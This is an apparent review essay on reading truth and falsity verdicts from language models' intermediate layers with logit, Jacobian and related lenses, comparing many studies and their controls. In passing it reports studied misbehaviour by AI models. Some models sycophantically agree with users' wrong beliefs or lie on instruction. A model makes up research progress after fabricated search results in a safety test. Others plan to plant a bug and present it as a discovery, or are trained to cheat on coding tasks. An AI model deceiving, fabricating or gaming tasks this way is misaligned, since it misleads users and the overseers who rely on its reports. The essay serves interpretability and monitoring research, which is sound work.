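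### Verdict tokens tracked through the layers

*Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, March 2026) is the most direct study of this kind. In their prompt, Lee and Yoshinaga tell the model that it is a strict logic engine and must answer with exactly one word, then give it a statement and ask whether the statement is true or false. They apply the logit lens to each layer and record the scores of "True", "Yes" and "Correct" on the affirmative side and "False", "No" and "Incorrect" on the negative side.

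Each word corresponds to several tokens, because "True", "true" and "TRUE" are separate entries in the vocabulary, with or without a leading space. The score of a word at layer $\ell$ is the average over its group $G$ of variants:

$$z_\ell(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G} z_\ell(t).$$

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which uses a similar prompt, also averages over variants, so that the result doesn't depend on how a model's tokenizer handles capitalisation. But averaging dilutes a gain in any single variant. If "True" with a leading space gains 6 points and the other five variants gain nothing, the average rises by only 1.

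Six scores per layer summarize the computation of Llama-3.1-8B in 192 numbers across its 32 layers, compared with 4,096 numbers in a single hidden state. Lee and Yoshinaga train a small neural network on these score trajectories to predict whether the statement is true. For comparison, they train a probe, a network of the same design, on the full hidden state of whichever layer works best.

The 6,084 statements come from an existing collection that covers six domains, including cities and scientific facts. The network always trains on five domains and is tested on the sixth, so it can't succeed by memorising which cities are in which countries. The table gives the percentage of statements each method classified correctly.

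| Model | Model's own answer | Hidden-state probe | Lens trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.81 | 75.03 | 73.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.92 | 86.73 | 86.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.98 | 90.47 | 90.69 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.89 | 88.47 | 86.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.73 | 91.26 | 90.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.10 | 90.76 | 89.85 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the trajectories are 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answer, a difference of about 43 statements out of 6,084. They lead the probe by about 13 statements, too few to rank the two methods. For a model of this size, someone who wants the verdict can read it from the output.

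Llama-3.2-1B's answers are no more accurate than chance, but a classifier using its trajectories labels almost three quarters of the statements correctly, so the layers contain information about truth that the answers don't show. A poor cutoff between "True" and "False" could produce this kind of gap. Suppose the final score for "True" is higher than the score for "False" by 5 points after every true statement and by 3 points after every false one. The model then always answers "True" and is right half the time, although a classifier with its cutoff at 4 would label every statement correctly. Lee and Yoshinaga don't report how often the model answered "True", and they don't test a classifier that uses only the final layer's scores. The 23-point gain in accuracy could therefore come from information that the later layers lose, from a better cutoff, or from both.

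These figures also come from a trained network. For Llama-3.2-1B, the network combines 96 scores, and looking only at the top-ranked word at some layer would not reach 74 per cent. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, the raw lens margin was a fairly weak predictor of whether an answer was correct. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was between 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on hidden states exceeded 0.95 for two of the three models on yes/no questions about images.

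A network trained on labels can also learn surface cues. According to Lee and Yoshinaga, the false statements in the collection come from swapping names or adding negations. If "not" is more common in the false statements of every domain, the network could use it to identify false statements even in a domain it has never seen, and only a template control would reveal this.

### Why an early "true" is weak evidence

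Lee and Yoshinaga also plot the rank of the highest-ranked token in each group, layer by layer. When Llama-3.2-3B answers correctly, the winning words rise quickly to the top and the losing words rank far lower. When it answers incorrectly, the gap is narrower, and the ranks of the losing words vary more between statements.

Affirmative words also tend to rise in earlier layers than negative ones, whether the statement is true or false. Lee and Yoshinaga call this an intrinsic affirmative bias and report it across their models, but they don't give a figure for its size. They suggest that the model affirms by default and needs additional layers to suppress "True" when it will answer "False".

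A made-up example shows how such a bias affects the evidence. Suppose that at layer 10, "True" outranks "False" for 95 per cent of true statements and 90 per cent of false ones. If half of all statements are true, seeing "True" ranked higher raises the probability that a statement is true from 50 to only 51 per cent, because $95/(95+90)\approx0.51$. Seeing "False" ranked higher is rarer but more informative, since it raises the probability that the statement is false to $10/(10+5)$, or 67 per cent.

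"True" may start with a higher score because it is a more common word, which is the frequency effect found on GPT-2, rather than because the model is disposed to agree. The order of the options may also contribute to the bias. The prompt always names "True" before "False", and Lee and Yoshinaga don't report a version with the order reversed.

Models' final answers also lean towards "Yes" in some settings. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that models favoured "Yes" over "No" on problems in propositional logic. But the preference was slightly weaker for claims about what is possible, and the models leaned towards "No" on claims about what is necessary. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rephrasing questions in a yes/no format significantly changed models' responses in English, German and Polish.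 So a preference for "True" on one type of question may not hold for another.

### Middle layers that are more accurate than the answer

The idea that a model's middle layers might be right when its answer is wrong goes back to Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models solved examples followed by a new case to classify. The examples had correct labels in one version and consistently wrong labels in the other, where every vegetable, for example, was labeled "sport". A model that imitates the wrong examples will label a new vegetable "sport" too.

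They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. They used calibrated accuracy so that a model's general preference for one label would not distort the results. With two labels, this measures how often the correct label's probability is higher than that label's median probability across the dataset. The 50.81 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B does not include this adjustment.

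With the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. It then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. GPT-J's final answers averaged 37.4 per cent accuracy with incorrect examples. When the researchers set the contribution of every layer after the 16th to zero, accuracy rose to 47.7 per cent. With correct examples, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

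The gain varied a lot. It was 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX, which is less than the standard error. But decoding Llama-2-7B at layer 19 beat its final answer on all 14 datasets.

Halawi and colleagues traced much of the damage to a few attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention. In GPT-J, switching off only the late heads raised accuracy to 47.6 per cent, nearly as much as removing the late layers entirely. Some of these heads copy the labels of earlier examples of the same class. Removing five of them, selected on a toy dataset, closed 38.9 per cent of the gap between correct and incorrect examples on average, while removing five random heads had little effect.

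A control experiment suggests, roughly, that the middle layers had not yet used the examples, and that their output reflected the ordinary meaning of the labels. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task, the middle layers did no better than chance on wrongly labelled examples. This hardly undermines the finding, since applying "Positive" correctly to a review requires information about the review. A more important limit is that words like "Positive" and "sport" are answer tokens, so the experiment shows which answer a middle layer favours, not whether it encodes that answer as true.

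Later experiments gave models a user's wrong opinion instead of wrong examples. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe one of the wrong options. On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit-lens scores favoured neither the correct option nor the user's in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, they moved towards the user's option, whereas without the opinion they moved towards the correct one. The scores never strongly favoured the correct option before shifting to the user's. Despite the paper's title, Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from forming.

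*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a finding closer to the 2023 result. Pandey used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model favoured one answer over its opposite at each layer, then compared trials where the model resisted a user's wrong belief with trials where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap had no early peak and was largest (1.9) at the final layer.

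Pandey interprets the early peaks as a correct answer that later layers override. The gap doesn't establish that, because it can shrink even if the wrong answer leads at every layer in the trials where the model gives in. For example, suppose the lead of the correct answer falls from $+12$ at an early layer to $+5$ at the last when the model resists, and goes from $-8$ to $-4$ when it gives in, staying negative throughout. The gap then shrinks from 20 to 9 without any override. Pandey attributes the missing peak in the 70-billion-parameter model to its size, but this is hard to tell from three models of different families. Halawi and colleagues saw no dependence on size in their smaller models.

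Whether the correct answer is visible in the middle layers seems to depend on what misleads the model. Wrong examples can leave it visible there, but a wrong opinion may keep it from appearing at all, at least in a form the logit lens can decode.

### How settled the prediction is

Other studies ignore which words a lens produces and look at how the probability is spread among them. The usual measure is entropy,

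$$H_\ell=-\sum_v p_\ell(v)\log_2 p_\ell(v),$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability at layer $\ell$ and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, instructed models either to tell the truth or to lie when completing a statement. They kept only statements on which the model could do both, and decoded the hidden state just before the answer. When the model lied, the decoded probabilities took more layers to approach the final output than when it told the truth, and they had higher entropy in the middle and later layers. The pattern held for three chat models and with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, although it was much weaker on one set of statements.

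Dombrowski and Corlouer think most of the difference in entropy arises because there are more ways to lie than to tell the truth, although they started from the idea that lying takes a model more work, as it seems to for people. For example, "The capital of France is" has one correct completion. If a lying model divides its probability equally among Rome, London, Madrid and Berlin, the entropy is 2 bits, and if an honest one puts everything on Paris, it is 0. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so this explanation predicts that the difference would largely disappear there. They suggest studying binary choices as a follow-up.

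Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used similar measurements to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct. For each layer, they recorded the entropy of the lens's output and how highly the lens ranked the token that the model went on to generate. They fed these measurements to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

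On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended quiz questions, the logit-lens features predicted correctness with 73 to 78 per cent accuracy across six models. For Llama-2-13B, accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. For Gemma-2-9B, the improvement was smaller, from 73.5 to 77.4 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. The tuned lens, available for three of the models, did no better than the logit lens.

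In all six models, features from the inner layers predicted correctness better than features from the final layer alone. This fits the idea that some information about correctness is lost or blurred before the output, but the inner layers also supply many more numbers to learn from. The most useful individual features were the final layer's entropy and the probability it gave to the chosen token. A classifier trained on the lens features had a higher AUC than one trained on hidden states in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the comparison was also uneven, because the lens classifier used every layer and the hidden-state classifier used only the best one.

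None of these measurements involves a verdict token. Entropy would stay the same if the same probabilities were assigned to different words. It measures how concentrated a prediction is, which is related to truth only to the extent that the model tends to be right when its predictions are concentrated. A model that has learned a popular misconception could complete it with low entropy at every layer.

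### A judgement, or just an answer in preparation?

In all of these experiments the model is asked for an answer, so a sceptic can argue that "True" decoded at layer 20 is only an early form of the model's next output.

The best evidence for this view comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct science questions with four options, some with a user's wrong opinion attached, and applied the logit lens at the position where the answer was due. Up to layer 16, each of the four letters had a share of about 25 per cent. After that, the share of the model's eventual answer rose sharply.

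They then took hidden states from the version without an opinion and put them, one layer at a time, into the version with one. If this moves the model back towards its original answer, the replaced hidden state must have carried some of the opinion's influence on the answer. The effect began around layer 12, so the opinion was already influencing the answer well before the lens output favoured either one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the logit lens detects when an answer is "output-ready" but misses information in any other form.

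The cue to answer can also change the hidden states. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted directions that separate true from false statements, with and without the question "Is the following correct?" in front. The question alone made little difference. The directions changed only when the prompt also ended with the cue "Answer", and it hardly mattered whether a colon or a full stop followed. A verdict decoded at that point may therefore not be present in the same form when the model merely reads the statement.

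The best reply is that GPT-J's middle layers were ten points more accurate than its output, which couldn't happen if the lens were only previewing that output. Calibrated accuracy rules out a standing preference for one label as the cause of the gap. Halawi and colleagues add that a good lens result means more than a good result from a trained probe, because a probe can find almost any property in a hidden state with thousands of numbers, whereas the lens finds the right answer along a direction that the model itself uses to produce its output.

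That reply is enough to rebut the claim that a lens only previews the final answer. It is less effective against the weaker claim that the lens shows a succession of candidate answers and never a judgement about any of them. "Positive" could have been GPT-J's candidate answer until the late attention heads replaced it with "Negative". Lee and Yoshinaga's data can't settle this either, because in their prompts the judgement and the answer are always the same word.

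The remedy is to have the model answer with symbols other than "true" and "false". For trained probes, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends that the symbol the model writes should not be predictable from the answer it stands for. With a lens, one could ask the model to write "K" if a statement is true and "M" if it is false, and swap the letters in half of the prompts. The answer the model was preparing to write would then appear as "K" or "M". If "true" still gained on "false" in the middle layers after true statements, regardless of which letter the model was about to write, the model would be computing a verdict and then translating it into a letter.

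## When truth words appear without being asked for

When a model is reading code or search results and nobody has asked for a verdict, a decoded "false" is less likely to be just the answer it is about to give. The model isn't especially likely to write "false" next, and the prompt hasn't made "true" and "false" rank above all other words, as a true-or-false question does.

An unrequested "false" could still reflect what the model is going to write, because the Jacobian lens can show a word several sentences before the model writes it. The word is therefore most informative when the model doesn't go on to write it or anything similar. Even then, it could apply to a claim, its source or the whole situation.

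### Buggy code, fabricated search results and an overdose

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the Jacobian lens showed "ERROR" at intermediate layers, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The word is ambiguous because programmers use it for both a mistake in the code and the message a program prints when it fails.

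Gurnee and colleagues got a more specific reading from Claude Haiku 4.5 with another method, the oracle lens. It uses a second language model, trained to propose short phrases whose directions together reconstruct as much of a hidden state as possible. At the indentation before a "return" statement, 67 per cent of the way through the model, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". Removing entries from a dictionary while looping over it is a real kind of bug, but Python calls the resulting error a RuntimeError. The wrong name could have come from Haiku's hidden state, or the second model may have added it. When Haiku continued the text from the same position, it wrote only "return d", so it wasn't about to report the bug.

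The search results come from a safety test of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. At one position in these results, the top decoded words included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison", along with the Chinese character for "fake". The model ignored the results in its reply and made up some progress in interpretability. It didn't mention any suspicion, so "false" is very unlikely to have been a word it was preparing to write.

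But the search results made false claims, came from an untrustworthy source and were meant to manipulate the model, so "false" could reflect any of these. Repeating the test with accurate claims inserted by an attacker would show whether "false" depends on whether the claims are false. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

A third example does have a control. A user tells Claude about taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and adds that all the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that remark, 58 per cent of the way through the model, the top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. Only the dose differed, so it must explain the change. The base model, which had no training as an assistant, showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

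Here, however, the words fit the reply the model is about to give. Gurnee and colleagues themselves argue that the trained model starts to represent its reply while it is still reading the user's message. The words also relate to danger rather than truth, since the user may really have taken 8,000 mg.

### What "fake" and "false" apply to

In other transcripts from Gurnee and colleagues, the same or similar words seem to apply to quite different things.

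| What the model was doing | Words in the list | What they probably describe |
|---|---|---|
| Reading fabricated search results | "fake", "injection", "false" | the text |
| Reading a staged scenario that tempts it to commit blackmail | "fake", "fictional" | the situation |
| Deciding to plant a bug and present it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" | its own plan |
| Reading a user's question about whether it saw the search results | "honest", "truth", "disclosure" | its own candour |
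| Continuing a response that starts with an option it had rejected | "BUT", "false", "despite" | a conflict with its preference |

The experiment on rejected options shows that "false" can appear when there is no false statement. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals with no accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. They then started its response with the option it had rejected and let it continue. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", "BUT" ranked high, and "false", "despite" and "although" were also common. The model argued for the imposed option in 88 per cent of cases, so "false" was not usually a sign that it was about to correct the choice.

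In this experiment, "false" seems to mark a conflict between the text and what the model would have generated. The same could be true of other unrequested verdicts. If a model would have completed "Paris is in" with "France", then "Paris is in Italy" is both false and in conflict with the model's output, so either signal would produce "false".

The closest test of a plainly false statement is a control in the same experiment. The researchers started the response with a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, and "false" appeared in both the base model and the trained one. But on the controls with wrong statements, the trained model nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn, so the word may have appeared because a correction was coming. The paper has no experiment in which a model merely reads true and false statements, so it doesn't show whether "false" ranks higher after "Paris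 is in Italy" than after "Paris is in France".

### Properties that a model uses but the lens doesn't name

A model may encode that a statement is false even when "false" is missing from the lens's list. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why. They gave the model the same passage after two different questions. One required it to predict the next word, which it can only do well by using some property of the text, such as its tense. The other required it to name that property. They then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name reached the lens's top ten.

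When asked for the next word of one passage, the model produced the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared at any position in the logit-lens decodings. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it produced "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions. With a passage about past events, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue the text.

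Four more passages tested spelling (British or American), register, grammatical number and tone. The property's name appeared at few or no positions under the first question and at several under the second. The model's predictions matched the property every time. For example, it continued the British-spelling passage with "colour".

The passage was identical, so only the question can explain the difference. A question about parts of speech might raise "noun" and "verb" as well as "adjective" by association, so telling whether the lens showed the right answer or just the topic would require comparing their ranks. This doubt applies only to the lists that contain the property's name. Where the name was missing, the model had still used the property, but the lens did not show it.

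Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with probes built from average differences between hidden states with and without a property. They removed the part of each probe that lay along the lens's word directions. A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" ranked low in the lens's list. When they told the model to imagine that a JavaScript function was written in Python, "python" rose in the list, but the reading of the Python-code probe barely changed. An instruction to imagine that a statement is false might put "false" in the list without changing how the model represents the statement.

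As with the logit lens, the absence of "false" is therefore only weak evidence that a statement is true. Suppose that, when nobody asks for a verdict, "false" reaches the top ten for 20 per cent of false statements and 1 per cent of true ones. If half of all statements are false, the probability that a statement is false rises from 50 to 95 per cent when the word appears, but falls only to 45 per cent when it doesn't.

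### A direction that decodes to "Nope" and "Wait"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working of four open models. On grade-school maths problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases even though they never corrected the mistake in their working. In one case, the model reached \$20 in its working and then answered \$18. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected itself openly, but it corrected silently in 20 per cent of cases.

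Silent corrections persisted on newly made problems, which suggests that the models had not just memorised the answers. They also persisted when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty working, which suggests that the models were not ignoring the working and solving the problem afresh.

To find a direction behind these corrections, Phan and colleagues ran 1,000 problems twice, once with an inserted error that the model silently corrected and once without an error. Both runs ended in the right answer. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each final answer, subtracted the clean run from the run with the error, and averaged the differences over all $N$ problems:

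$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{error}}(q)-\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{clean}}(q)\right).$$

Phan and colleagues averaged over many problems, which cancels most of what is specific to any one of them, and called the result the critique vector. They then decoded it with the logit lens. For Qwen3-4B at layer 29, the top two words were "wrongly" and "Nope", and the list also contained "really", "that" and the fragment "oque". For the largest DeepSeek-R1 model at layer 57, the top word was "Wait", followed by Chinese words for "but actually" and "but", and then "however".

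"Nope" can't be a preview of the answer here, because nobody asked for a verdict and the answers in both runs were right. It could reflect the clash between faulty working and a correct answer, which occurs only in the runs with an error. Phan and colleagues address the related worry that the vector marks only corrupted working. They found that corrected and uncorrected runs have different hidden states, although both contain corrupted working. The clash could still explain this difference, because it is also missing when the model repeats the error in its answer.

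Adding the vector to the hidden states made the models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. The models had to read a solution and give the number of the wrong step, or −1 if there was none. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions to competition maths problems, accuracy on flawed solutions rose by about 5 percentage points for all four models when the vector was added. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers several kinds of logical reasoning, it rose from 52 to 56 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

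Accuracy on correct solutions sometimes fell, notably for Qwen3-4B, so part of the gain may come from the models being more inclined to find fault. That can't explain the whole gain, because the models had to locate the error and their overall scores still rose. But reasoning models often write "Wait" before they recheck something, and Phan and colleagues found that appending "Wait" to the working also helped the models recover from inserted errors. The vector may encode a tendency to recheck rather than a judgement that a particular step is false.

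### Doubt measured with a fixed list of words

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, fixed their words in advance. They took words for doubt and certainty from earlier studies and sorted them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. With the Jacobian lens's matrix, they turned each word into a direction at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. For each category $c$, they averaged the directions of the doubt words into $\mu_c^+$ and those of the certainty words into $\mu_c^-$, and took the difference, scaled to length one:

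$$b_c=\frac{\mu_c^+-\mu_c^-}{\lVert\mu_c^+-\mu_c^-\rVert}.$$

This method extends the true–false margin from two words to two groups of words, and it needs no labels for which answers are correct. Braun and colleagues made the four directions perpendicular to one another, then combined the readings along them into a doubt score. They measured this score at the marker that ends the model's written reasoning.

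They tested how well this score predicted wrong answers on four benchmarks of maths, factual and specialist questions. They compared it with other measures, including the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions during the reasoning and a measure obtained by asking the model to assess its own answer in a second pass. The table gives the AUC in per cent, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. It compares only answers of similar length, because wrong answers tend to be longer and length alone predicts errors quite well.

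| Model | Doubt words | Entropy | Doubt words × entropy | Model asked to assess its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 60.7 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 68.3 | 53.0 |

In all three models, the unrequested doubt words predicted errors better than the verdict the model gave on request. They were clearly better than entropy only in Magistral, but the product of the two predicted errors best in all three, so the doubt words carry some information that entropy lacks. Adding one of the directions to the hidden states could make a model hesitate on simple questions.

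But by the end of its reasoning, a model may have written "maybe" or "I'm not sure" many times, and the hidden state at the marker could just summarise that text. Counting the doubt words in the written reasoning would be a useful comparison. Doubting an answer is also different from thinking it is false.

Braun and colleagues also use the four directions to show which kind of doubt each token expresses. In an answer about whether Hamlet loved Ophelia, the word "play" counts as ambiguity and the closing "her" as general uncertainty. Each token gets a share for each direction, and the shares always add up to one, so even a token the model is confident about gets some mixture of doubts. As Braun and colleagues note, the shares don't indicate how much uncertainty is present.

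### False positives and striking examples

Many of the unprompted readings from Gurnee and colleagues come from single transcripts, and these are hard to weigh without knowing how many lists the researchers looked through. A transcript of 2,000 tokens, decoded at 25 layers with ten words per list, has 500,000 entries. If each entry had a one in 100,000 chance of being a spurious "fake", the word would appear about five times.

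Tests with fixed words and a control model are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" at the start of responses to 40 ordinary coding requests. In a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, these words were frequent at a response's opening "I". A control model without that training showed essentially none, which suggests that false positives are rare on such prompts. But the words were already common when the model had only trained on documents describing the cheating and had not yet practised on any coding tasks. They may reflect what the model had read about rather than an intention to deceive in that response.

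False positives matter more when the property is rare. To detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, Gurnee and colleagues scored its hidden states on "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with another method, which translates hidden states into written descriptions and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. On the flagged positions and 594 others, the AUC was 0.853. At that AUC, a cutoff that catches 75 per cent of the flagged positions might also catch 20 per cent of the rest. Over all 94,000 positions, it would catch about 150 of the flagged positions and produce almost 19,000 false positives.

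Nanda expected false positives too, and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reading on the search results impressed Nanda because it suggested that the model suspected a prompt injection, which Nanda would not otherwise have considered.

A commenter on Nanda's review tested whether a public Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when the model silently followed a hint in a question, using criteria fixed in advance. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a lead too small to meet the commenter's criterion. On versions of the questions without hints but with the original labels, the lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter counted this as chance and concluded that the lens was not detecting hidden behaviour where there was none. But if chance is 0.5, the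 whole interval is above it, so some of the lens's success may have come from the questions themselves.

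## Separating a verdict from the wording of the prompt

The phrasing of a prompt can move "false" up a decoded list even if the model has not computed whether the statement is true. In November 2026, three researchers reported, after testing matched control prompts, that wording accounted for most of what they had first taken for verdicts inside a small model. One difference between "false" words and "true" words remained, and its interpretation depends on which features of the wording the controls ruled out.

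### Surface cues that raise "false"

Some prompts are worded so that the next word is likely to be a verdict. An adjective such as "true", "false" or "absurd" would normally follow "Therefore, the claim that Paris is in Italy is", while a noun would normally follow "The currency used in Italy is". The wording of the first prompt will make both "true" and "false" more likely, whatever claim it contains.

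Single words in the prompt can raise the score for "false" by association. "Not" and "denies" are common in texts about false claims, so a model might score "false" higher after "Nobody denies that Paris is not in Italy", which is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found a related effect in trained probes. In early layers, the dominant direction sorted affirmative statements correctly but negated ones backwards. At layer 7 it explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, compared with 10 per cent for a direction that worked on both kinds of statement. By the middle layers the second direction explained more, so a verdict decoded early is more likely to reflect the presence of "not" than one decoded later.

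If the instructions contain the word "false", attention can carry it to later positions. A statement that repeats its premise word for word also agrees with it, so a model could detect agreement by detecting the repetition.

Some tokens are ambiguous. For example, "no" can reject a claim or begin a phrase such as "no one" or "no longer". The prompt's format can also reveal the label. If all the contradictions in a test come from a dataset with short questions and two options, and all the entailments from one with long questions and four, prompt length predicts the relation. Word frequency adds to these problems, as the experiment on GPT-2 showed.

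### Three findings and their controls

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Their framework was neutrosophic logic, which gives every statement separate degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity that need not add up to one. They made a list of words for each:

- **Support (T):** true, correct, accurate, valid, confirmed, truth, factual.
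- **Refutation (F):** false, incorrect, wrong, myth, invalid, inaccurate, impossible, mistaken.
- **Hedging (I):** depends, maybe, unclear, uncertain, possibly, perhaps, disputed, unknown, debated, ambiguous.

They added spelling variants and Chinese equivalents that fit in one token. They left out "not", "no" and "yes" because these words had ranked high in every condition of a pilot, including prompts with nothing to judge.

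For each list they added up the probabilities $q_\ell(t)$ that the lens gave to its tokens at layer $\ell$, and took the logarithm. For refutation this is

$$m_F=\log_{10}\sum_{t\in F} q_\ell(t),$$

so an increase of 1 (one order of magnitude) means ten times as much probability. The most probable token dominates such a sum. A single word such as "myth" can therefore determine the whole refutation mass, unlike in Lee and Yoshinaga's averages.

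The first set of prompts had three conditions with 20 items each. In the conflict condition, an authoritative source asserted a fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended "Therefore, the claim that … is". In the belief condition, a user expressed belief in a common myth and the prompt ended "Based on my belief, the answer to whether … is". The control condition used plain facts, such as "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues took their readings at the second-to-last token. They excluded layers 18 to 21, where even the plain facts gave unstable results, and kept layers 22 to 30.

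Conflict raised the refutation mass far above its level for plain facts. The mass then fell by a median of 2.4 orders of magnitude towards the last layer, as if later layers were suppressing a verdict formed earlier. False beliefs produced a lot of hedging, which outweighed refutation in all 20 items.

But the three conditions also had different sentence frames, so Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues ran a control for each pattern.

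| First finding | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict raises refutation by 2.4 to 4.7 orders of magnitude, depending on the layer | Same frame, but the weaker source agrees | Refutation still rises by 2.4 to 3.5 orders |
| False beliefs produce hedging | Same frame, but the beliefs are true | No detectable difference in hedging at any layer |
| The model suppresses its verdict | Let the model write 12 more tokens | It states a verdict in 17 of 20 cases |

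Prompts whose sources agreed with each other also increased refutation, so most of the rise came from the prompt's framing. Conflict between sources added only about one order of magnitude, which was barely significant. The hedging came from the phrase "the answer to whether", because "depends" is a natural way to continue it.

The verdict words probably appear suppressed at the second-to-last token because the next word there is "is". The last few layers of a lens mostly show the next token, so "is" would displace the verdict words, even though the model was about to write a verdict right after it.

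### The balance of "false" against "true"

The surviving measure compares the two masses within a prompt:

$$B=\log_{10}F-\log_{10}T,$$

where $F$ and $T$ are the total probabilities of the refutation and support lists. It is positive when refutation has more probability and negative when support has more.

Suppose that in a neutral frame $F$ is 0.00003 and $T$ is 0.000001. Refutation is then 30 times as probable as support, and $B=\log_{10}30\approx1.5$. A frame that invites a verdict might multiply both by 1,000, to 0.03 and 0.001. Although $F$ is now much larger, $B$ is unchanged. A frame's effect cancels only if it multiplies $F$ and $T$ by the same factor. "It is a myth that" might multiply $F$ by ten and leave $T$ unchanged, which would raise $B$ by 1 even if the model made no judgement about the statement.

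In the same frame, Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues found a $B$ of about +1.5 when the sources conflicted, meaning that refutation was roughly 30 times as probable as support. When the sources agreed, $B$ was about −1.6, so support was roughly 40 times as probable as refutation. Both values moved closer to zero in later layers, reaching +0.7 and −0.9 at layer 30. The sign of $B$ correctly identified 18 of the 20 conflict prompts and 17 of the 20 agreement prompts, and $B$ was higher in the conflict version of 19 of the 20 items.

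When each list contains one word, $B$ is the score of "false" minus the score of "true", divided by $\ln 10\approx2.3$. $B$ therefore extends the true–false margin to groups of words, with the sign reversed.

### Truth, evidence or the word "denies"?

In both versions of every prompt, the underlying claim is true and the authoritative source asserts it. Only the last source's statement changes. The table shows the expected sign of $B$ in two cases: if it follows whether the claim is actually true, and if it follows the last source's statement.

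| Claim | Last source | Expected if $B$ follows truth | Expected if $B$ follows the last source | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | confirms it | negative | negative | about −1.6 |
| True | denies it | negative | positive | about +1.5 |
| False | confirms it | positive | negative | no data |
| False | denies it | positive | positive | no data |

The second row alone rules out the statement's actual truth as the main influence on $B$. It also counts against the model having weighted the sources by authority, since the result went against the more authoritative source.

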